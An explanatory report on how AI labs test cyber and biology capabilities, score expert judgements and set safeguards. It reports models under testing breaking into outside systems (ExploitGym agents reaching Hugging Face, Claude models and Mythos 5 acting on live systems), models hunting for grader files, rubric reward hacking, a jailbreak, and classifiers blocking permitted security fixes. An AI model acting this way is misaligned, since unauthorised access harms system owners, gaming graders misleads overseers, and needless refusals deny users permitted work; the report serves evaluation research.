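A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to plan an attack and carry it out across several machines. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 cyber range scenarios OpenAI ran it through. In one, the model had to work out a network's detection rules and was temporarily locked out if it set off too many alarms. GPT-5.5 passed that scenario, which the two previous models had failed.

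OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded once in 16 attempts. This is a sensible way to estimate the most a model can do, but a real intruder who failed 15 times might have alerted the defenders long before succeeding. A practitioner would also want to know how detectable the failed attempts were.

The UK AI Security Institute built harder ranges. One, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the GPT-5.6 family, completed it in seven of ten attempts. Sol never finished a similar range with additional protections, including antivirus software on every machine, although it reached step 21 of 23 three times. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security once it was inside, but cautioned that real company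 networks are larger and more complex.

Irregular used two of its own tests. In CyScenarioBench, the model carries out long operations and has to recover from its own failures. In FrontierCyber, the model receives a goal and current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no flaw planted for it to find. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported large gains on both. The table compares three OpenAI models on these outside tests.

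| Test | Evaluator | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, attempts completed | UK AI Security Institute | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | No result in the system card |
| CyScenarioBench, average success rate | Irregular | 26% | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | Irregular | 5% (July) | 10% (July), 15% (September) | 38% (September) |

Small differences in the table mean little. In April, the institute had reported one success in ten for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, rather than two. Sol's FrontierCyber score rose from 10% to 15% between two rounds of testing, probably because the set of challenges had changed. Irregular therefore compared Astra with Sol on the same version of FrontierCyber.

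The FrontierCyber results also show that it is hard to predict which challenges will be difficult for a model. Irregular groups the challenges by predicted difficulty, but Astra solved 39% of the Hard ones and only 30% of the Medium ones. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges, the top group. Experts can probably tell a very hard target from an easy one, but their finer distinctions may reflect what is difficult for people rather than for models.

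Security staff can also spot scores that may be inflated. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI suspected that exposure to old flaws during training had inflated the score, a problem known as contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

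### Human baselines and worrying scores

A model's test score is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do on the same test. OpenAI has published such human baselines for biology. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, recruited 36 virology experts for a test on solving laboratory problems, and their average score was 22%. OpenAI used 31%, its estimate of an 80th-percentile expert's score, as the level that would indicate High capability. Astra scored 56% on the test.

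OpenAI reported Astra's cyber results without comparable human scores. It mainly compared Astra with Sol, which shows how fast models are improving but not how much Astra adds to what an attacker could already do. The institute estimates that an expert would need 20 hours for The Last Ones, but this figure does not measure how many experts would succeed.

A controlled trial could measure uplift more directly. As the Frontier Model Forum describes it, researchers give one group the model and another group the usual tools, such as a search engine, and compare how well they do. Practitioners could make the trial more realistic by choosing the second group's tools. A comparison with people who have only a search engine would exaggerate uplift if real attackers also use automated scanners and downloadable models.

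After setting a baseline, the lab chooses a score that would be worrying. Two of OpenAI's biology tests show how expert opinion can influence this choice. One asked a model to pick the protein design that works from five similar candidates. In April, OpenAI proposed 50% as the level of concern, reasoning that errors add up over the many steps of a biological project. By September, it put the threshold at 30%, based on a survey of 20 independent experts and the judgement of its own specialists. For a test of DNA design, the threshold rose from winning 80% of comparisons with an existing design tool to winning 90%.

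The first change made the test more cautious and the second made it less so. Neither affected a decision, because GPT-5.5 and Astra scored far below all four thresholds. OpenAI has since retired both tests. It consulted 14 outside experts on where to set the thresholds for the replacements, and acknowledged that the choice was difficult.

How a lab scores refusals can matter more than where it sets the threshold. On a test of hands-on biological knowledge with a threshold of 80%, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly and refused many of the others. When OpenAI counted those refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%, which suggests that the model is above the level of concern rather than below it. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper limit, since someone who got past the refusals might obtain the answers.

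### OpenAI's three cyber tiers

The Astra system card gives no equivalent cut-off scores for cybersecurity, so staff have to compare the test results with thresholds written in words. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 has three tiers for cyberattacks, and Tiers 2 and 3 closely match the High and Critical levels of the company's *Preparedness Framework*.

| Tier | What the model can do | Terms that need expert judgement |
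|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help to active operations that use known methods | "material" |
| 2 | Gives small organisations substantial uplift by removing bottlenecks to larger operations. It might automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting operationally relevant flaws | "substantial", "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" |
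| 3 | Finds zero-days of all severity levels and builds working exploits for them in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | "many", "hardened", "critical", "novel" |

OpenAI calls these thresholds "measurable", but staff cannot measure anything against them until someone defines terms such as "reasonably hardened". A company might install security updates promptly and require a second login factor, but have nobody watching for alerts at night. Whether it counts as reasonably hardened depends partly on how well similar companies protect themselves, which people who investigate break-ins are likely to know. Meta's framework, as quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, is more specific and gives a fully patched network with multi-factor authentication as an example of good protection. That is easier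 to test, but it leaves out whether anyone is monitoring the network.

The definition of "reasonably hardened" can change a model's tier. The UK institute found that Sol could attack small company networks with no active defences and little monitoring. Few security practitioners would call such a network reasonably hardened, so this result alone would not put Sol in Tier 2 for automating whole attacks. Sol could still reach Tier 2 by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws.

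Judging whether a flaw is "operationally relevant" requires a different kind of knowledge. A real flaw can be useless to an intruder, for example because exploiting it only crashes the program. A practitioner would ask whether the attack works reliably on ordinary settings and what it lets the intruder do next. Irregular made this kind of judgement about GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was already treating as High. Using the threshold's wording, Irregular found that the model gave significant uplift to novices and moderately skilled attackers, and might remove bottlenecks by automating work on operationally relevant flaws.

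Tier 3 is also open to interpretation, because people could disagree about how many systems count as "many" and whether a browser is critical. The answers affect what a lab has to do before release, so the lab has an interest in how its staff interpret the terms. Outside practitioners could help by agreeing on definitions and examples before anyone sees the results.

### How OpenAI judged Astra

GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 practice-network scenarios, but OpenAI did not rate it Critical because it had failed to build a complete working attack on hardened, real-world software. Astra built one a few months later.

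In the system card, published two days after *Path to Astra*, OpenAI identified the experts behind its "expert-led assessments" as its own staff. In most security research with AI, a person suggests where to look and stops the model from following dead ends. Despite the name, OpenAI's experts only kept the test safe and checked the results. They could not offer ideas or influence the research, because the company wanted to know what Astra could do alone.

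The experts' checks still made the test more realistic. After 29 hours, Astra had built a chain of attacks that ran code outside the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates web content from the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some protections that ordinary users have. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which it did in another 12 hours. Without that correction, critics could have dismissed the result as an attack on a weakened target. Astra also took less than 12 hours to build an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

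Irregular's results were less dramatic. Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in several real products, including a widely used database system. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra also broke into a browser engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so the attack alone would not have taken over an ordinary user's browser.

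The two sets of findings are compatible because the targets and conditions differed. OpenAI gave Astra web access and let it run up to 64 helper agents at once, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. But the clearest published evidence that Astra could defeat hardened targets came from the company that made it, and there is no record that outside experts checked that evidence before the decision. The makers of the affected software can confirm the flaws, because OpenAI reported them, but they cannot say whether two successes amount to "many" systems.

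In this case, OpenAI's own experts supported the more cautious rating. The company had already announced in August that it could not rule out Critical capability, and its governance framework describes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when staff cannot rule out that it has. That rule reduces the damage from a mistaken expert judgement. An outside adviser who thinks a test underestimates a model only has to raise enough doubt, not prove the model is dangerous.

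OpenAI's leadership later judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for a public launch, after the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation informed by an internal report on the safeguards.

### Keeping the models contained

In these tests, testers have a capable model attack a target, often with its usual safeguards switched off, so a badly designed test can itself cause a security incident. In 2026, models under cyber testing at both OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems. Agents that OpenAI was running on a test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened its isolation, network controls and monitoring, and it held back some larger training runs for longer.

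On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three evaluations. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026), the company blamed "a failure of operational security" and the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. Specialist evaluators can face the same problem as labs. In early August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests, though it found no resulting harm.

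Anthropic now requires outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation, keep cyber tests offline by default, define what the model may access, and monitor it continuously. These are familiar tasks for security engineers. Anthropic's review of its own recent evaluations uncovered several configuration mistakes that models had exploited, although none had led to an intrusion elsewhere. An expert at writing hacking challenges may not be the right person to find such mistakes, so a lab also needs people who build and inspect isolated networks and who assume that the model might attack the test environment.

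In October, 420 scientists called for stronger containment in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They want organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models to adopt high-assurance containment immediately, starting by disconnecting these models from the internet. They also propose an international body, set up in consultation with AI and cybersecurity experts, to standardise good practice and record containment failures. Organisations would have to report these failures, and the reports would eventually become public. The signatories argue that better-behaved models and stronger containment are both necessary, and that the AI and security communities will have to work together to find the right balance.

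Containing a model by cutting it off from the internet can make a test less realistic. Real attackers can look up documentation, download tools and communicate with other machines, so the model may do worse in the test than it would when attackers use it. Security practitioners can make the test more realistic by building local copies of the services an attack would need. They can also help estimate how much better the model could do with internet access.

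## How is expert judgement turned into a score, and how far do experts agree?

A computer can check whether a model broke into a practice network, but not whether it gave a suicidal user good advice or was right to refuse a stranger's request for an exploit. For such questions, a lab asks experts to judge a sample of answers, then tries to apply their standards to thousands more. Labs publish almost nothing about how cyber advisers judge answers or how often they agree. Much more is public about medicine, mental health and virology, so the evidence in this section comes from those fields.

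### From expert opinion to a rubric

The usual tool is a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question, each worth a number of points. Experts write or review realistic scenarios, then write the criteria. Some criteria deduct points for things an answer should not do. A second panel or, more often, an AI model then checks each answer against the criteria and adds up the points. To test whether the AI grader is reliable, the lab compares its verdicts with experts' verdicts on a sample of answers.

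OpenAI built its HealthBench test this way in 2025, with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The test has 5,000 conversations and, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 48,562 criteria. AI models generated some of the conversations, and others came from people trying to make models fail. Meeting a criterion can add up to 10 points to an answer's score or subtract up to 10.

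The grader is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. It agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI tested this on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, using 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyses those judgements and cites agreement of 55% to 75% both between physicians and between the model and physicians.

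The grader's reported macro F1 score was 0.709. This measure gives equal weight to how well a grader identifies criteria that an answer meets and criteria that it fails. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them that often, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

Models have improved quickly on HealthBench. OpenAI reported scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o and 67.2% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. GPT-5 scored 46.2% on a harder set of conversations and 95.7% on a version limited to criteria that at least two physicians had validated. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 reported a score of 62.7% in June 2026.

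In April 2026, OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians. About a third of its examples come from doctors who were looking for weaknesses in the models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported that ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 60.5, according to LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*. Mythos 5 scored 66.0, but Anthropic grades the test differently, so the two results don't show which model is better.

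The physicians' low score could mean that their answers were poor, or that the rubrics require more than a doctor would normally write. A later comparison in OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) helps to separate these explanations. A separate panel of physicians compared 3,500 responses from colleagues and models, and rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every quality they considered, including accuracy and completeness. The models' lead is therefore probably more than an artefact of the rubrics, although their tendency to write long answers may have helped them on completeness.

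### Clinicians and sensitive conversations

Experts can also rate answers directly. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* described a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, separate from the company's well-being council. More than 170 of them had recently helped with conversations about mental health by writing ideal answers, rating the models' answers, or commenting on OpenAI's general approach.

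Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers from an updated GPT-5 and earlier models. The updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, 42% fewer when users seemed emotionally dependent on the model, and 52% fewer when they mentioned suicide or self-harm.

OpenAI's headline figure was higher, at 65% to 80%. It was the company's estimate of how much less often the model departed from OpenAI's written guidelines than the August version of GPT-5. Outside experts reviewed the guidelines but did not produce the estimate.

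OpenAI's automatic tests showed an even larger improvement than the clinicians' ratings. On difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, the share of answers graded as meeting the guidelines rose from 27% for the previous version of GPT-5 to 92% for the new one. That is almost 90% fewer failures, whereas the clinicians found 39% fewer than with GPT-4o. The two comparisons used different starting models and different conversations, so the gap doesn't prove that the automatic grader was too lenient. But someone who saw only the automatic score might conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

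The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of answers. OpenAI called this "fair" reliability and acknowledged that experts sometimes disagree about the best response.

### A misuse test written by virologists

SecureBio used experts differently in its 2025 Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can help with practical laboratory problems. Each question describes an experiment, and the model must identify what went wrong or what to do next. The test covers dual-use methods, but SecureBio left out material it judged too hazardous.

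SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the organisation made the test. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and an average of almost six years. 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and writers and reviewers didn't know each other's identities. After SecureBio removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, 322 remained, 221 of which include an image.

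In the multiple-choice version, each question lists four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Even with four statements, a random selection would be right less than 7% of the time.

Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the experts on the questions they had answered. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in SecureBio's pre-release testing and beat every expert. Astra's 56% in September appears to come from a version of this test, since the expert averages are almost the same.

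Models that anyone can download are now at a similar level, at least on questions without images. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) used the 107 text-only questions from a revised version of the test. Experts had averaged 21.1% on these questions. The best of 13 models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, and Reflection's Beam scored 52%.

The experts' low scores partly reflect disagreement among experts, because the official answer to each question is the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse than it had expected at identifying the consensus, and that models were surprisingly good at it. It also found several questions on which models consistently disagreed with the official answer, so some of the models' remaining "errors" may be mistakes by the virologists.

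Doing well on the test doesn't prove that a model could help someone carry out an attack. Reflection AI notes that the test does not measure whether a person using the model would succeed in the laboratory, or whether the model would agree to help with something harmful. Its main advantage is that several AI labs use it. TakeoverBench chose it for *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks dangerous capabilities, because labs share it through the Frontier Model Forum.

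### Agreement and chance

When experts agree on 74% of answers, their standards may have much less in common than the figure suggests. Suppose two experts review the same 100 answers. Each accepts 80 and rejects 20, and they agree on 74. If each had chosen which 80 to accept at random, both would have accepted about 64 (100 × 0.8 × 0.8) and both would have rejected about 4 (100 × 0.2 × 0.2), so they would have agreed on about 68 by chance.

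Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement the experts achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. In this example, the experts disagree on 26 answers, so each rejected 13 that the other accepted. Both rejected only 7. If the first expert calls an answer unsafe, the chance that the second does too is only 35%. For a lab trying to identify unsafe answers, that figure is more informative than the 74% overall agreement.

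The table shows how kappa changes with the share of answers each expert accepts, while raw agreement stays at 74%.

| Answers each expert accepts | Both accept | Both reject | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 37 | 37 | 50% | 0.48 |
| 70 of 100 | 57 | 17 | 58% | 0.38 |
| 80 of 100 | 67 | 7 | 68% | 0.19 |
| 85 of 100 | 72 | 2 | 74.5% | −0.02 |

OpenAI's clinicians could be in any of these rows. The company published the clinicians' raw agreement of 71% to 77% but not how often they accepted an answer, so outsiders can't calculate kappa. On a widely used scale, "fair" means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40, but OpenAI did not say whether it used that scale.

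In HealthBench, physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and almost all cases had exactly two raters. If all the criteria are treated alike, these figures give a rough kappa of 0.37. *MHSafeEval* (2026) reports a similar kappa for an automatic grader. The grader and two experts judged whether replies in 100 counselling dialogues were harmful. The grader agreed with the experts in 77.9% to 86.8% of cases, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

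Kappa can also mislead when nearly every answer is good, because a few disagreements can then bring it close to zero. A low value may therefore reflect an easy set of answers rather than careless experts. A lab should publish kappa with raw agreement and the share of answers each expert accepted.

### Why experts disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench verdicts, so training or replacing unusually strict or lenient raters would probably not remove much of the disagreement. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% when there was real medical uncertainty and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Doctors can apparently agree that an answer handles an open medical question well, but they disagree more when they have to guess at the patient's situation.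 Even so, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Security experts may have the same difficulty, because it is rarely clear from a request for an exploit who is asking or who owns the target. A lab could reduce disagreement by including those facts in its scenarios, but it also needs some scenarios without them, so that experts can judge what the model should do when it doesn't know.

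Some disagreement among experts is about values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers on eight qualities, using five-point scales, after a 90-minute practice session together. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and the researchers regard anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers involving hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, and least about those involving ADHD.

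Interviews showed that each psychiatrist had applied a consistent standard. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold answer might make a person close the chat and not try again. The third gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. This psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 for boundaries, including almost all of those the first psychiatrist had given a 4.

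Clinicians agree much more closely in some studies. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians and a GPT-4o grader rated chatbot conversations about suicide with a reliability of 0.76, where 1 is perfect. Reliability was about the same among the clinicians alone. They were judging specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot checked if the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. Compared with the three psychiatrists' ratings, this result suggests that experts can agree on what a chatbot did while disagreeing on how good its answer was. That explanation is plausible but not established, because one study had only three psychiatrists and the two studies used different rating methods.

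### Average, take the cautious view or publish the spread?

Averaging ratings works well when experts share a standard and make occasional mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. In the psychiatrists' study, averaging all three ratings raised overall reliability from 0.27 to 0.53. But if one psychiatrist gives an answer a 4 because it recommends professional help, and another gives it a 2 because it never mentions being an AI, the average is a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's view. A model trained on that average would learn a standard that Jafari and colleagues warn may not match any clinical approach.

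A lab could instead be cautious and reject an answer if any expert does. This makes sense when a missed danger would be far worse than an unnecessary refusal. But the rule gets stricter with every expert the lab adds. If five experts each independently rejected 20% of answers, the lab would reject about 67%. It can also be unclear which view is cautious. The psychiatrist who worried about cold answers thought an overly guarded reply could put someone at risk, much as a refusal can harm a hospital's security team during an attack.

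Publishing the spread means reporting how many experts accepted each answer, and scoring models separately on the contested ones. Borgohain and Mariathas favour keeping the full range of verdicts because it lets readers distinguish a model that was wrong from one that sided with a minority of physicians. Doing this would take more raters than most tests have. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had only two, so a disagreement was usually one against one. Publishing the spread also doesn't settle how the model should behave, since the model still has to give the user some answer.

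How a lab handles disagreement between experts should depend on the cause. If a scenario lacks facts, the lab can add them and ask again, and it can average the ratings to even out occasional mistakes. Where experts hold different values, someone at the company has to choose between them, and outsiders can judge that choice only if the lab publishes the spread of ratings and its reasons. For the most severe harms, the lab could commit to the cautious view before anyone sees the ratings, so that staff can't pick whichever scoring rule lets a model pass.

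### What happens when models train on the score

A score built with experts is most informative before developers start optimising for it. OpenAI's physicians now help improve and test its models. By June 2026, they had reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, and OpenAI turns their feedback into rubrics and evaluation criteria. Using the same experts for both makes sense if they are right about what patients need, but anything they overlook is likely to be missing from both the training and the test.

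Rubrics can overlook serious errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted a single medical error, such as a wrong dose, into each of a set of answers written by o3. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, checked a sample, and in 80.3% of their reviews they concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. When the researchers scored both versions of each answer with HealthBench's rubrics, the most common result was a tie.

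The study's summary measure is 1 if the rubric always scores the original answer above the version with a planted error, and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. HealthBench scored 0.599. HealthBench Professional scored close to 0.5, perhaps because it has about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in HealthBench. A rubric that checks whether an answer recommends the right drug can give full marks to a hundredfold overdose if no criterion mentions the dose. Because the errors were planted, the study doesn't show how often models make such mistakes on their own.

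Training can make such gaps worse, because a model may learn to collect points without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces one cause to the way rubrics add up points. The usual formula is

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (sum of the positive wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the number of points for a criterion and sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The result is then limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling a patient to go to hospital and 5 points for each of six easier criteria. An answer that meets only the easier ones scores 75%. An answer that sends the patient to hospital but meets only three of the others scores 62.5%. A lab can prevent this by requiring an answer to meet certain criteria together before it earns any of their points.

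*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) documents the effect in a trained model. Strong AI judges preferred the trained model to the original when they used the rubric, but similar judges preferred the original when they compared the answers without it. The rubric gave more credit for covering every point than it took away for inaccuracy, irrelevance or excessive length. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), rubric scores on subjects outside the training material rose at first and then fell as training continued. The paper proposes scoring a random selection of the criteria each time, so that the model can't rely on a fixed list.

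Models may also reason about the grader during a test. When Reflection AI gave models a DNA design task to complete on a computer, several speculated about how it would be graded. Two, including Reflection's own, searched for files that might contain instructions or expected answers, but found nothing that helped.

A cybersecurity rubric could have the same problem. If it gave points for asking about authorisation, a model could learn to ask and then write the exploit whatever the user replied. Varying the criteria would help only if some covered what the model does after the reply. A lab could also ask defenders who had no part in writing the rubric to judge complete conversations without it. The lab could then investigate the conversations where their judgements differed from the score.

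## How does practitioners' advice change safeguards and access rules?

A practitioner's advice affects users only when a lab builds it into a written rule, the model's training, a classifier, account monitoring, or the conditions for getting extra abilities. Each of these controls a different part of how a request is handled, so changing one may make no difference to a user if another still blocks the request.

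### Where advice can take effect

Anthropic's Safeguards team writes the company's usage policy, which sets out what users may do. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the team also works with the staff who train the model, so that the model learns which requests to refuse and how to discuss sensitive subjects.

Once a model is in use, classifiers can stop an answer or add instructions that steer the model away from a harmful one. To monitor use over longer periods, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for patterns that look harmful only in combination, such as an automated influence operation. Access rules relax some of these safeguards for vetted users.

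A classifier can block a user who is following the usage policy. In November 2026, a safeguard stopped an engineer's one-line security fix to the engineer's own product. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), a German news report, pointed out that Anthropic's usage policy of 12 November explicitly permits security research on systems the user owns or operates. Under the same policy, a block does not in itself mean that the user broke a rule. If advisers had persuaded Anthropic to include those provisions, they would have improved the policy but not helped the engineer.

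OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) shows how much the choice of safeguard layer matters. It reports how often OpenAI's models responded to requests for advanced security work, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of these requests with all its safeguards on, and to only 2.0% without the guardrails outside the model that screen requests, because the model itself had learned to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, responded to 95.0%.

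For these requests, defenders would have gained almost nothing by persuading OpenAI to relax its classifiers, but a great deal by persuading it to retrain the model. The test covers only high-risk work, so it doesn't show how much the looser screening helps with routine tasks such as analysing malware. It also measures only whether a model responds, not how good the answer is.

### Policy vulnerability testing

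Anthropic checks its written rules with outside experts through what it calls policy vulnerability testing. The experts identify areas of concern in their field. Testers then give the model difficult prompts on those subjects and compare its answers with the policy's aims. Anthropic uses the findings to revise the policy, the training or the detection systems.

In a 2024 account of its work on elections, Anthropic said it followed the experts' close reading of answers with automated tests, which cover far more prompts, and tested the model again after making changes. Without retesting, a lab would not know whether the advice it acted on had worked.

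The best-documented result is a modest change made for the 2024 US election. Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, to find out when Claude might give voters outdated information. It then added a banner that directed people with election questions to sources such as TurboVote. Anthropic also credits ThroughLine, an online crisis support company, with helping it decide how models should respond to people who mention self-harm. Anthropic used those lessons to train Claude to answer with more care instead of refusing to engage.

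Anthropic named terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health as its partners' fields, but not cybersecurity. For cyber risks, it described tests of dangerous capabilities with governments and private companies. In July 2026, Anthropic still listed policy vulnerability testing as a current practice, without saying which subjects the testing had recently covered. Working defenders may have tested the cyber rules this way, but there is no public record of it.

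The method also probably finds harmful answers more easily than wrongful refusals, because it starts from what experts fear a model might do. To find the refusals, a lab could ask defenders to list their routine tasks, then check that its safeguards allow each one. The Frontier Risk Council's advice on GPT-5.5 seems to have had a similar aim, but OpenAI has not publicly attributed any particular change in its access rules to that advice.

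### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories and trained Fable 5's classifiers to tell them apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Building ransomware, hiding from antivirus software, sabotaging a power or water system | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
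| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, incident response, installing patches | Allow, apart from some false positives |

The safety margin is a band of benign and low-risk requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. The company would prefer to allow many of the blocked requests, but a classifier can't classify every request correctly. If it blocked only requests that looked harmful, an attacker whose request looked slightly less harmful than it was would get through.

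The margin also protects against some jailbreaks. A user who rewords a request to look slightly safer may get past the edge of the blocked area, but would mostly get low-risk help there. Getting a working exploit would take a much stronger jailbreak.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 legitimate requests and 100 harmful ones, and its classifier gives each a risk score from 0 to 100. The lab can widen the margin by lowering the score at which it blocks requests.

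| Lowest score blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Extra legitimate requests blocked for each extra harmful one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 12 | – |
| 40 | 500 | 4 | 50 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1 | 500 |

In this example, blocking each of the last few harmful requests produces ten times as many false positives as blocking each of the earlier ones. Practitioners can help a lab judge whether blocking those last few justifies the extra false positives. They can also help it train a classifier that better separates harmful requests from legitimate ones, which would reduce false positives without letting more harmful requests through.

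Anthropic revised its biology classifier in August 2026. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules for what it blocks, and described harmless uses in more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback on the changes, used the revised rules to produce new training data, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the number of biology requests rerouted from Fable 5 to a less capable model fell by about 85%.

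Anthropic wrote only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement weakened protection. They also can't tell what the outside experts contributed, because Anthropic did not say which of their suggestions it adopted. People with everyday health questions gained the most. Fable 5 still refused much of what professional biologists need, including help with virology and molecular design.

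Safeguards can start flagging more harmless requests again at short notice. In June, after the reported jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

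Access schemes give defenders a way around the margin. OpenAI first named participants in Trusted Access for Cyber in April 2026. They included Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, large security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and specialists such as SpecterOps, which tests companies' defences.

OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for using its models. The first recipients were Socket and Semgrep, which help secure software components that other programs rely on, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which research vulnerabilities. The US and UK government institutes that test AI models received GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

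The scheme is now part of a product line called Daybreak and has two tiers. Under the rules OpenAI published in late November, Daybreak Blue is for defensive tasks such as incident response, malware analysis and checking patches. Its users get fewer refusals on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol they get the same safeguards as everyone else.

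Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. It reduces refusals on the newest general models and includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval. Only organisations can apply for Red. Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18. OpenAI said in November that they must also have an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key.

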